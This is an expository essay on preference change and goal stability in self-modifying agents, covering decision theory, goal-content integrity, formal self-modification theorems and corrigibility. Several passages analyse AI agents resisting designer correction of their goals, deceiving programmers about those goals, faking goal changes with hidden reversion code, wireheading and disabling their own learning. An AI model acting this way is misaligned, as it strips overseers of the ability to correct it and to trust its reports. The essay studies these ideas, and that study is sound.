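# Preference change and goal stability in self-modifying agents

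## What a change of preferences is, and who is to judge it

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of the theory takes the wants as given and covers only how the agent should pursue them. But wants change, and sometimes an agent can foresee the change or cause it. Someone who has a child or emigrates may expect to care about different things afterwards. A program able to rewrite its own code could in principle replace its objective.

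Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own later decision-making, including its goals. The agent that exists afterwards is its successor, whether that is the same person ten years later or a newly built system. The agent and its successor may disagree about whether the change was a good idea, but only the earlier agent decides whether to make it. Philosophers call an agent at one moment, considered apart from its past and future, a time-slice, so this is a disagreement between two time-slices of one agent.

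### Expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent does not know which outcome an act will bring, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about decisions that alter the decider's values, writes the rule like this:

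V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × U(a & s)

Here V(a) is the expected utility of an act a. The sum runs over every state s the world might be in, P(s‖a) is the agent's confidence in s supposing that it does a, and U(a & s) is the utility of doing a in that state. An act is irrational if some other available act has a higher V.

Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of units of some good it produces. One method yields 10 units for certain. A second yields 16 if a machine part holds and 2 if it breaks. If the agent thinks the part has a 50% chance of holding, the second method has an expected utility of 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 2 = 9, so the agent should use the first. The agent then reads an engineer's report and raises its estimate to 75%. The second method now has an expected utility of 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 2 = 12.5, and the agent's preference between the methods reverses.

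An agent that switches from one method of producing A to another has changed its preferences in one sense, but it still wants exactly what it wanted before. Producing A is its final goal, which it wants for its own sake. Using a particular method is an instrumental goal, which it holds only because of what it believes about getting A. Instrumental goals ought to shift with the evidence, and explaining why takes no special theory of rationality. People's instrumental goals do shift. According to the research review in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), psychologists often find that people keep a goal while changing the actions that serve it.

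A change in final goals is different, though new information can trigger one too. Suppose a keen hunter watches a film about deer and never wants to hunt again. The film may have contained facts that bear on something the hunter already cared about, such as animal suffering, so that the old goals plus the new facts explain the new preference. If they don't explain it, the film changed the hunter's final goals. The test is whether the earlier agent, given the new information but with its final goals held fixed, would form the new preference.

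### Can one explain every change of taste away?

Many economists would rather not admit the hunter's second case. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice contain no genuine preference change. The most ambitious defence of that practice is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker 1977), which proposes that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. The title is a Latin proverb meaning that there is no disputing about tastes. The paper gives it a new reading, in which there is nothing to dispute because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and look the same to everyone.

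Stigler and Becker treat preferences as fixed for what people ultimately want, rather than for the things they buy. They call these ultimate wants commodities, and each household makes them for itself out of purchases, time and skill. A commodity has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", the cost of making one more unit. When behaviour changes, the economist looks for a change in shadow prices or incomes and assumes that the preference for the commodity has stayed the same.

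Stigler and Becker use the example of music, where Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker argue that the taste does not change. In their account, the listener produces "music appreciation" from listening time and accumulated skill, and each hour of listening adds to the skill. An hour therefore yields more appreciation for a practised listener than for a novice, so the shadow price of appreciation falls as skill grows, and people consume more of it.

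Heroin works in the opposite way. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it now reduces the user's capacity to produce it later, so its shadow price rises. Suppose a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses a year later. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight still goes from ten doses to sixteen. Heroin use rises while euphoria falls, without any increase in craving in the model. This result requires inelastic demand, meaning that the user cuts back on euphoria only a little as its shadow price rises. Stigler and Becker therefore reverse the usual view that addiction makes demand inelastic, and hold that inelastic demand produces the addiction.

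They treat advertising similarly. An advertisement leads buyers to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product yields more of some commodity such as prestige, which lowers the perceived price of that commodity. Young people adapt to a new environment faster than their elders because they have more years in which to benefit from new skills, not because novelty appeals to them more.

Stigler and Becker's argument is ingenious, and it is a good corrective to the habit of citing a change in tastes whenever other explanations fail. They admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains, but it looks weaker by that standard. Heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of a nervous system, a drug that alters it could easily alter them. A fixed-taste model that fits the behaviour also doesn't show that the tastes were fixed,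 because a model with enough freedom to invent hidden commodities can fit almost anything.

The philosopher Richard Bradley made a version of this last complaint, arguing that to keep tastes constant one must suppose changes in people's underlying beliefs, which may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace and no better constrained by evidence. Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) describes three models that differ in what they allow to change. In the first, classical conditioning, only the agent's information changes. The agent learns something for certain and adjusts its other beliefs to match. The second, named after Richard Jeffrey, also lets prior beliefs shift, as when a glimpse in poor light makes an agent more confident of something but not certain. Both models hold fundamental desires fixed, while the third, generalised conditioning,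 lets them change too.

The third model has a simple form when beliefs stay put and only desires change. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, derives it from Bradley's equations:

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ (v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)) × p(Aᵢ|X)

The Aᵢ are a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, v and v\* are the desirabilities before and after the change, and p(Aᵢ|X) is the probability of Aᵢ given X. If only one Aᵢ changes in desirability, the desirability of X changes in proportion to p(Aᵢ|X). Suppose a woman comes to value living by the sea 6 points more than she did, and values living inland as before. A job with an even chance of a seaside posting then becomes 0.5 × 6 = 3 points more desirable to her.

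A rigorous model of changing desires exists, so economists cannot dismiss such changes by saying that nobody knows how to handle them. But the model is so general that it rules out very little. Bradley showed that for any earlier and later state of mind, there is some set of possibilities on which generalised conditioning leads from the first to the second.

Grüne-Yanoff illustrates the gap with three restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then samples the menus and comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. At least one other preference must now change, and three strict rankings would restore consistency: Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan; or Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. Bradley's model does not determine which one the diner should adopt. Grüne-Yanoff would add a principle of conservatism, that an agent should change no more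 than it must, partly because revision takes effort and partly because long-term plans need stable preferences. Counting reversed pairs rules out the last ranking, which reverses all three of the diner's original comparisons, but leaves the other two tied. Even a perfect rule of this kind would only cover how to adjust to a new preference the diner already has, whereas an agent considering self-modification has to decide whether to acquire one.

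### The upgrade

The agent from the earlier example cares only about A and will produce 10 units of it. Someone offers it an upgrade that would make it more capable but leave it caring only about a different good, B. It would then produce 24 units of B, with 6 units of A as a by-product.

| | Units of A | Units of B |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the upgrade | 10 | 0 |
| Accept the upgrade | 6 | 24 |

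The agent knows all these figures, so no new information can settle the matter. Pettigrew describes a similar human case. Aneri must choose between a job in conservation, which suits her because she now values self-direction, and one in the police, which would frustrate her as she is now. She also knows that police training would probably teach her to value conformity more, and that the police job would then fit her new values slightly better than the conservation job fits her current ones.

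A fixed-taste model like Stigler and Becker's may be harmless for predicting what people buy, but applied to the upgrade it would decide by assumption whether the agent should accept. Under such a model, the agent has only ever wanted a commodity called success, which it makes out of A today and would make out of B tomorrow. The upgrade is then a better production technique that raises success from 10 to 24, so the agent should accept. But the agent in the example wants A, and no amount of B counts as success to it. The two descriptions fit the same behaviour before and after the upgrade, and differ only over whether the agent should accept it.

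Expected utility theory does not settle the question either. Its formula contains a utility function U, but does not specify whose function to use, or from what date, when an agent has different ones at different times. The agent applies the formula correctly whether it uses its present function and compares 10 with 6, or uses its successor's and compares 0 with 24.

Multiplying every number in a utility function by the same positive amount, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. The successor's 24 could as well be 2.4 or 24,000, so the fact that 24 is more than 10 does not show that the upgrade is a net gain. Comparing the successor's utilities with the present agent's requires a further assumption about a common scale.

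Pettigrew considers the reply that the agent should simply consult its present utilities, since these already include whatever concern it has for its later goals. Pettigrew grants this to anyone who thinks a utility function merely summarises an agent's preferences between acts, but holds that utilities are real features of a mind from which its preferences follow. That leaves open which utilities should count. On either view, the reply is little help to an agent that is in doubt because it has not yet formed a preference about the upgrade.

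The remaining question is which standard, if any, the agent should use. An agent using the present-goal standard judges a modification by the goals it has when it decides. It declines because 6 units of A are fewer than 10. This is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged as a means to achieving them. An agent using the later-goal standard judges by the goals it will have afterwards, and the 24 units of B favor accepting. An agent using the aggregation standard judges by a weighted sum of the utilities of its selves at different times, so the answer depends on the weights and the common scale.

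The later-goal standard needs more care than that suggests, because the agent's later goals depend on what it does. If it accepts the change, its successor will care about B and be glad it accepted, but if it declines, its later self will still care about A and be glad it declined. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, describes both this pattern, in which people will prefer whichever life they choose, and its opposite, in which they will prefer the one they turned down. Pettigrew's Cheragh faces the second. If she writes her novel, the work will raise her literary standards above what the book can meet, and she will wish she had not written it. If she does not write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had.

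The remaining view is that rationality sets no standard for changes of this kind. On this view, rationality requires only that an agent take the means it believes necessary to its ends. While the agent wants only A, it would be irrational to trade 10 units for 6. But rationality doesn't require the agent to keep wanting A, so it would make no mistake if it simply stopped.

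## The case for judging changes by present goals

The best-known defence of the present-goal standard comes from two papers about artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect their utility functions unless something counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the argument more carefully. Little in it is peculiar to computers, and it applies equally to a person who can foresee a change of values. Spelled out, it runs like this:

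1. An agent treats a change to its goals like any other action, and picks the action that does best by the goals it has at that moment.
2. Those goals concern what happens later, after the change would have taken effect.
3. What happens later depends partly on the successor, which will pursue its own goals.
4. A successor that shares the agent's present goals will usually achieve more of them than a successor that doesn't.
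5. So the agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals.

An agent that wants A has a purely instrumental reason to keep that goal, which is that having an agent that wants A helps bring A about. It need not be attached to wanting A. The argument applies to final goals but not to instrumental ones. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing helps them with most of their goals.

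Omohundro pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards. The agent benefits permanently from a faster algorithm, but by its present goals, even a slight change to those goals does permanent damage. A mutation or a malicious suggestion might give an agent that loves books the goal of burning them, and it would then work against what it had cared about. Omohundro therefore expects self-modifying systems to study themselves closely before they change anything. He also expects them to write their goals down explicitly, because later versions will modify themselves too and will need to know what to preserve.

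Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals may be more fundamental to a software agent than staying alive. An agent that can copy itself, swap memories and download skills has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as another with the same final goals carries on the work.

### Gandhi and the pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave the standard example. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to commit murder, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. In the version on the forum LessWrong, *Preference stability*, he refuses because he predicts that he would murder people after taking it. He might be perfectly content afterward, but that doesn't affect his decision, because what he cares about now is the number of murders, not how content he will be.

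The example is persuasive partly because it involves morality, though. Gandhi presumably believes that murder is wrong, so he may be refusing the pill on moral grounds and not because it would frustrate his goals. A defender of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to it, raised this objection in a forum discussion. An argument meant to cover every kind of agent can't assume that there are moral facts for those agents to believe in.

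*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example with no moral content. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, wants only to make paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. Since it still wants only paperclips, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep the old one.

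Both cases assume that the agent scores the future with its current utility function. A designer could instead build an agent that scored each future with the function it would have then, and that agent would take any pill that made it easy to please. The agent also has to know what the pill does. According to *Preference stability*, less advanced agents may be unable to tell which modifications would preserve their goals, so they may have no safe way to improve themselves even though they would want one.

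Wireheading seems consistent with this argument, although it can look like a counterexample. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it will increase the number directly instead of playing chess. Miller and colleagues say that the robot's goal has not changed, because it was always to have a high number and the designers misdescribed it. But this explanation also means that nobody can use the argument to predict what a system will protect without first knowing its real goals.

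### What the standard permits

The agent in the upgrade example declines because 6 units of A are fewer than 10. If the successor would instead produce 12 units of A as a by-product, the agent should accept, even though it knows its successor won't care about A at all.

The present-goal standard therefore permits some goal drift in exchange for capability, and we can calculate how much the agent would give up to avoid that drift. Suppose a second version of the upgrade would leave the agent's goals unchanged and yield 20 units of A. The agent would give up as many as 8 of those units to get this version instead of the one that yields 12. If only the goal-changing version is available, the agent accepts it, because 12 units is more than the 10 it would get without upgrading.

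The same reasoning applies when an upgrade only risks changing the agent's goals. Suppose an upgrade yields 20 units of A if the goals survive and none if they don't, and the chance that they don't is p. The expected yield is 20 × (1 − p), which exceeds the 10 units from refusing whenever p is below 50%. An agent using the present-goal standard would therefore accept a 40% chance of losing its goals, while an agent that treated preserving them as an absolute rule would refuse at any p above zero. The successor would then judge the next upgrade by whatever goals it had, so a series of such upgrades could leave the agent with goals very different from its original ones.

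Goal-content integrity does not forbid bargains like these, though it is easy to read it that way, partly because Gandhi's pill offers him nothing in return. If taking the pill would also prevent a massacre, a Gandhi who cared only about the total number of murders would have to compare the number it would prevent with the number he would be likely to commit afterwards.

### When an agent should change its own goals

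Bostrom lists four factors that can lead an agent to change its final goals on purpose. One is social signalling. If others can see what an agent wants, its goals affect how they treat it, and an agent that nobody trusts may miss out on good deals. Another is that others may have preferences about the agent's goals themselves, and the agent may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. A son who wants his devout mother to be happy has some reason to become devout. A third is that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the sort of agent that acts from compassion.

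The last factor is the memory that a utility function takes up. Suppose one part of an agent's utility function has a one in a thousand chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then be worth 100 units of A. Keeping that part is worth 0.1 units on average. If the memory it uses could otherwise yield 1 unit, the agent should delete that part.

Omohundro has a similar list of three cases, including the storage case. In the oddest, an agent's utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero, so its best option is to overwrite that function with one that is always zero. In the third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and lets its rivals see it, to deter them from attacking.

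These cases all arise, as Omohundro observes, because a utility function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. It takes up memory, other agents may be able to read it, and its owner may have preferences about it. The argument for keeping one's goals depends on the tacit assumption that they affect the future only through what the successor does, but in these cases they also affect it in some other way. The cases are still consistent with the present-goal standard, because the agent changes its goals only when it expects the change to serve its present goals.

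People often seem relaxed about letting their goals drift, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what their goals are. But someone who decides to have a child may not much like children now, yet fully expect to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent, which require the new goal. In either case, the change serves the person's present goals. This may be true of many parents, but the explanation has the same weakness as Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, because one can nearly always suppose that a change served some earlier goal.

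### A promise worth changing for

Miller and colleagues develop the signalling case in the most detail. In one of their games, Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, which promises to reward her if she is nice. The game has no stated payoffs, but they are easy to add.

| Alice | Agent | Units of A | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Gives no reward | 10 | 0 |
| Nice | Keeps its promise | 14 | 2 |
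| Nice | Breaks its promise | 18 | −1 |

Once Alice has been nice, the agent gains 4 units of A by breaking its promise. Alice expects this, so she is mean and the agent gets 10 units. Both would have preferred that she be nice and the agent keep its promise.

Now suppose the agent adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 5 whenever it breaks a promise. Breaking the promise is worth 18 − 5 = 13 to the modified agent and keeping it is worth 14, so it will keep the promise. If Alice can see the change, she will be nice, and the agent will end up with 14 units of A. By its original goals, that is 4 units better than it would otherwise have got. Under the present-goal standard, it should therefore make the change.

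Miller and colleagues argue that in cases like this, changing its goals is part of the agent's best behaviour, even though it may seem that the agent could get more A by just keeping its promises and leaving its goals alone. Alice has to act first, and she responds to the agent's goals. She knows that unless the agent can bind itself in some other way, its old goals would favour cheating as soon as she had acted.

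They expect such changes mainly when the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, cares how others treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. Alice doesn't need to be certain that the change is genuine. If she gives that probability p, being nice is worth 2p − (1 − p) to her, which is positive whenever p is above one third.

That gives the agent a motive to fake the change, since it would get 18 units if it fooled her. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake, and many AIs to adopt goals that others can easily verify. They also consider an AI that really changes its goals but hides a program that will later change them back. After the change, the AI would no longer want to revert, so it would search itself for any such program.

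In repeated dealings, a reputation for honesty might serve the same purpose without any change of goals. But reputations are less reliable when agents can rewrite their goals, because an agent that had lost others' trust could regain it by modifying itself, and so would have less to lose by cheating.

The paper opens with a story about a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are growing afraid of it. The AI considers promising to look after them, but sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so. Miller and colleagues think that an AI far more powerful than anyone else would have no need to change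 its utility function, while one in fierce competition with its equals might abandon almost all of its original one.

A series of such changes can also end very badly by the standards of the agent that made the first one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that seal an alliance by each giving half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Each expects this to produce more of its own favourite. Then a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. By their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks from avoiding a war outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, even though both changes passed the present-goal test at the time. It could have protected itself by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change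 that would be bad by its original goals. But an ally may not trust an agent that still uses its old goals to decide whether to keep the new ones.

### Testing the argument with random desires

Omohundro and Bostrom say that the reason to keep one's goals applies to a very wide range of goals, but neither offers a way to check. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim by drawing an agent's desires at random and working out which choices they would favour. The desires assign a number to each "world", or way things might turn out. The numbers are drawn independently, with no bias towards any world, and are spread symmetrically around a common average.

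In a single choice between two acts, desires drawn this way are exactly as likely to favour one act as the other, whatever the acts may be. The result changes when one choice leads to another. Suppose an agent first decides whether to keep its desires or change them, and then gets either *a* or *b*. If it changes its desires, the new ones will make it choose *a*. There are four worlds, since it can get either prize with either set of desires, but changing and then getting *b* will never happen. That leaves three values that matter to the decision:

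- D(keep, *a*), the value it now places on keeping its desires and getting *a*
- D(keep, *b*), the value it now places on keeping them and getting *b*
- D(change, *a*), the value it now places on changing them and getting *a*

If the agent keeps its desires, it will pick whichever prize it likes better, so keeping them is worth the larger of the first two values. Suppose the values are 3, 7 and 5. Keeping is worth 7 and changing is worth 5, so the agent keeps its desires. It would change them only if D(change, *a*) were the largest of the three.

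Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the three values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability is two in three, because each value is equally likely to be the largest. With nine prizes instead of two, the same reasoning gives nine in ten. Much of the advantage of keeping its desires is that the agent can still choose between the prizes by its present standards.

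The random draw allows for agents that care whether their desires change, and some of them will prefer the change for its own sake. The case for keeping one's desires is simpler for an agent that cares only about the prizes, because it never gains by changing them. If it prefers *a*, it gets *a* either way, and if it prefers *b*, it would lose *b* by changing its desires.

But the choices an agent faces matter too, and Gallow gives a counterexample. An agent must repeatedly press one of two buttons, and at first it wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. An agent determined to protect its goal would press the right button forever and never press the left. If it presses the left button instead, its successor will press the right one and change the goal back. Over ten rounds, it gets five left presses instead of none.

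Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Protecting one's goals may also not be worth the resources it takes. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of an accidental goal change that would make it lose 10 units of A. A safeguard that removed the risk would save 1 unit on average, so the agent shouldn't give up 2 units for it.

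Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible of the tendencies Bostrom predicts, which also include self-preservation and acquiring resources. But Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so claims only that keeping one's desires is the more likely choice in "a great many" of them. Gallow also assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are drawn at random. Real agents' desires aren't, and Gallow allows that an AI trained for some task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

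### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also assumes that keeping a goal promotes it, meaning it makes the agent more likely to achieve it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what "more likely" is relative to, and shows that the obvious answers fail.

Three ways of defining when an act promotes a goal, each based on the probability of success, misclassify some acts. The first compares the act with doing nothing. On this definition doing nothing could never promote a goal, but it does when a job applicant will get the post unless they pester the department. The second compares the act with not doing it. Suppose an email to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job, and an applicant who didn't write to the chair would write to the dean. Writing to the chair would guarantee success but wouldn't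 count as promoting it, because the email to the dean would have done so too. The third compares the probability of success before and after the act. A diligent academic who will probably publish regularly might start with a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing only sporadically would lower the chance to 75%, so it would count as working against tenure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

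Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative, so reasons that depend on promotion are also relative to alternatives. A claim about such reasons can therefore sound alarming but be harmless. For example, a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, almost whatever his goals are, but this is no cause to avoid him unless he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources rather than none, but many goals give it no reason to acquire extreme levels rather than moderate ones. Sharadin argues that the main rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

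Sharadin's main example is resources, but the objection also applies to goals. Almost any agent has a reason to keep its goals rather than have them scrambled for no benefit, but it may have no reason to keep them rather than accept an upgrade that changes them and yields 12 units of A instead of 10. The present-goal standard still holds, because an agent that maximises expected utility already compares specific alternatives. The objection is a bigger problem for the prediction that advanced agents will keep their goals, since whether they do depends on what they could gain by giving them up.

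## What formal models of self-modifying agents prove

The argument for keeping one's goals assumes that the agent foresees how a modification would change its later choices and judges the results by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and works out what happens when either assumption fails.

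### Actions that change the agent

The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to maximise rewards. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. Its history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and its policy is the rule that picks an action for each possible history. A utility function scores each step from 0 to 1. The agent gives later scores less weight by using a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. It multiplies the next step's score by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, scoring 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, a constant score of c is worth c / (1 − γ).

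In most such models, actions affect only the outside world. Everitt and colleagues add a second part to every action. In their policy model, the agent chooses a move in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step. In their utility model, it chooses a move and its next utility function, and its successor then follows the best policy for that function. An agent remains unmodified if it chooses the policy or utility function it already has.

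Agents in the model can make almost any modification at any step, which is more than real agents can do. This makes the model a severe test of goal stability, because an agent that would leave its goals alone with this much freedom would also do so with less.

### Three agents

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value an action. In the formulas below, h′ is the history including the action and the percept that follows it, E is the average over the percepts the agent thinks possible, and V(h′, π) is the value of following policy π from then on.

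- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_next(h′) + γ V(h′, π_now)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π_now)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π_next)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future by their present utility function. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy even if it modifies itself, while the realistic agent knows that its successor will follow the modified policy.

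Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug, typing a certain command instead of a move replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent would average 0.6 a step without the command. If it entered the command, its successor would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and would average only 0.1 a step by the original function.

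| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps |

The realistic agent uses the present-goal standard, and the hedonistic agent uses a version of the later-goal standard. The example shows that the later-goal standard can work badly for an agent that can choose its later goals, because the best choice is then whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. The hedonistic agent's comparison of 10 with 6 also requires a common scale, which exists in the model only because every function runs from 0 to 1 by convention.

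### The three theorems

Theorem 14 shows that no policy is worth more to the hedonistic agent than switching to the utility function that always returns 1. No step can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 / (1 − γ), and the new function reaches that maximum whatever happens. In the formula above, the agent ignores how the change will affect its later choices, but Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent result holds if it foresees those effects.

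After the switch, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues also allow for a milder outcome in which it doesn't mind being shut down.

According to Theorem 15, the ignorant agent is indifferent between all modifications. If two plans differ only in the modification made at one step, the agent takes the same action in the world under both, so it expects the same percepts. It scores them with the same utility function and wrongly predicts that it will respond to them as it would have before the modification. It therefore assigns both plans the same value. As a result, the agent has no reason to seek a change to its goals or to avoid one that would ruin it. Agents are often ignorant in this sense if their designers assumed that actions could never affect the agent itself.

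Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

1. The agent's first action is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose it has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would do worse than the original policy, by the original utility function, after some percept.
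3. The original policy would do at least as well as this successor after every percept, and strictly better after that one.
4. The agent gives every percept some positive probability, so handing over to the successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy.
5. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't hand over, and its next action will be optimal too.

Even an unlikely lapse is enough to rule out a successor. Suppose a successor would match the original policy except after a percept with a probability of 1%, where it would achieve 5 instead of 6. By handing over, the agent would lose 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 in expectation, while it would lose nothing by keeping its policy.

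Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well, since these agents maximise the quantity used to measure their performance. The theorem doesn't show that an agent ought to be realistic, because the designer chooses the value function, and with it the standard of performance, before the proof begins. A hedonistic agent that rewrites its goal makes no mistake by its own value function and does badly only when measured by its original utility function.

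### What the result adds to Hibbard's

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent of the realistic kind will not modify itself, provided it keeps its current policy in a tie. Suppose, for contradiction, that at some point the agent would do strictly better by switching to another policy. Then it would do strictly better after at least one of the percepts that might follow. But after that percept, the current policy would already choose the best available combination of action and next policy, so no other policy could do better.

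By convention, the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Hibbard finds this reasonable, because a change that brings no benefit is hardly worth the effort. But the result depends heavily on this convention. An ignorant agent that followed it would also never modify itself, because it sees every choice of modification as a tie.

Everitt and colleagues don't need the tie-breaking convention, because their realistic agent will only adopt policies that serve its original goal equally well, however it breaks ties. Hibbard showed that an agent has some optimal choice that avoids harmful changes to its goals, while Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal choice by a realistic agent avoids them.

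Neither result rules out learning. Hibbard's agent improves its predictions by reviewing its history, and this updating is already part of the policy it keeps. Everitt and colleagues also allow harmless changes, such as making the agent's code faster without altering what it does. A designer who penalised all self-modifications to prevent the dangerous ones would lose these benefits.

### What the theorems leave out

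The agents in these proofs optimise perfectly and know exactly what each modification would do. The proofs therefore don't cover an agent that has to guess the effects of a modification, or one that could become more capable by changing itself. The upgrade that would yield 12 units of A but change the agent's goals can't arise in this model, because the agent already chooses as well as possible.

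The agent's beliefs and utility functions also don't depend on the record of modifications. Two histories with the same moves and percepts get the same score and lead to the same predictions, even if the agent rewrote itself in one of them. So nobody in the agent's environment can react to its goals. The model can't represent Alice, who was nice to an AI only if she could see that it had given itself a reason to keep its promise. It also leaves out the memory that a utility function takes up. Theorem 16's assumptions exclude the cases in which Bostrom, Omohundro, and Miller and colleagues expect an agent to change its goals on purpose, so the theorem is compatible with their claims.

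The guarantee also covers only histories the agent reaches. A realistic chess agent might adopt a successor that would play terribly after an opening it never uses. This shouldn't matter as long as the agent avoids that opening, but it could if the agent made a mistake or someone else took over for a few moves.

Finally, the theorem doesn't rule out wireheading. A realistic chess agent whose goal is to receive high rewards may still tamper with the chess program so that it reports a win after every move.

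### The cost of keeping one's goals

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the first utility function, so their result is reassuring only if that function is a good one. Suppose the designers of the chess agent meant to reward sound play but accidentally rewarded quick wins, and now want to correct this. The agent expects a utility of 6 by its existing function if they leave that function alone, and 4 if they correct it. It would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to stop them.

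Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They point out that an agent doesn't become more cooperative when it learns that its designers intended a different goal, because it still judges the correction by the goal it has. It now also has a motive to deceive its programmers about that goal. Penalising deception doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

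A realistic agent may also remove useful behaviors from itself. Designers often make a learning agent occasionally try actions that look inferior, so that it doesn't get stuck with false beliefs about the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that exploring this way usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop.

### Agents that learn what to value

One response is to build an agent that learns what to value instead of starting with a fixed goal. Whether this works depends on how the designer sets up the learning. Suppose an agent can make 10 units of A or 10 units of B, and thinks its designer is equally likely to ask for either.

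In a bad design, the agent initially values A, and a request for B would replace its utility function with one that values B. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 units of A if it keeps listening, but gets 10 if it disables its own learning. A realistic agent would therefore disable its learning, as Everitt and colleagues predict for any value learner whose initial utility function changes as it learns.

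In a better design, the agent has one permanent goal, which is to make whichever good the designer wants. It expects to make 10 units of the right good if it listens and only 5 if it has to guess, so it has an incentive to keep learning. A request for B now changes the agent's beliefs about how to achieve its final goal, not the goal itself. In a similar proposal by Daniel Dewey, which Hibbard summarises, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and adjusts the probability of each one as it observes more.

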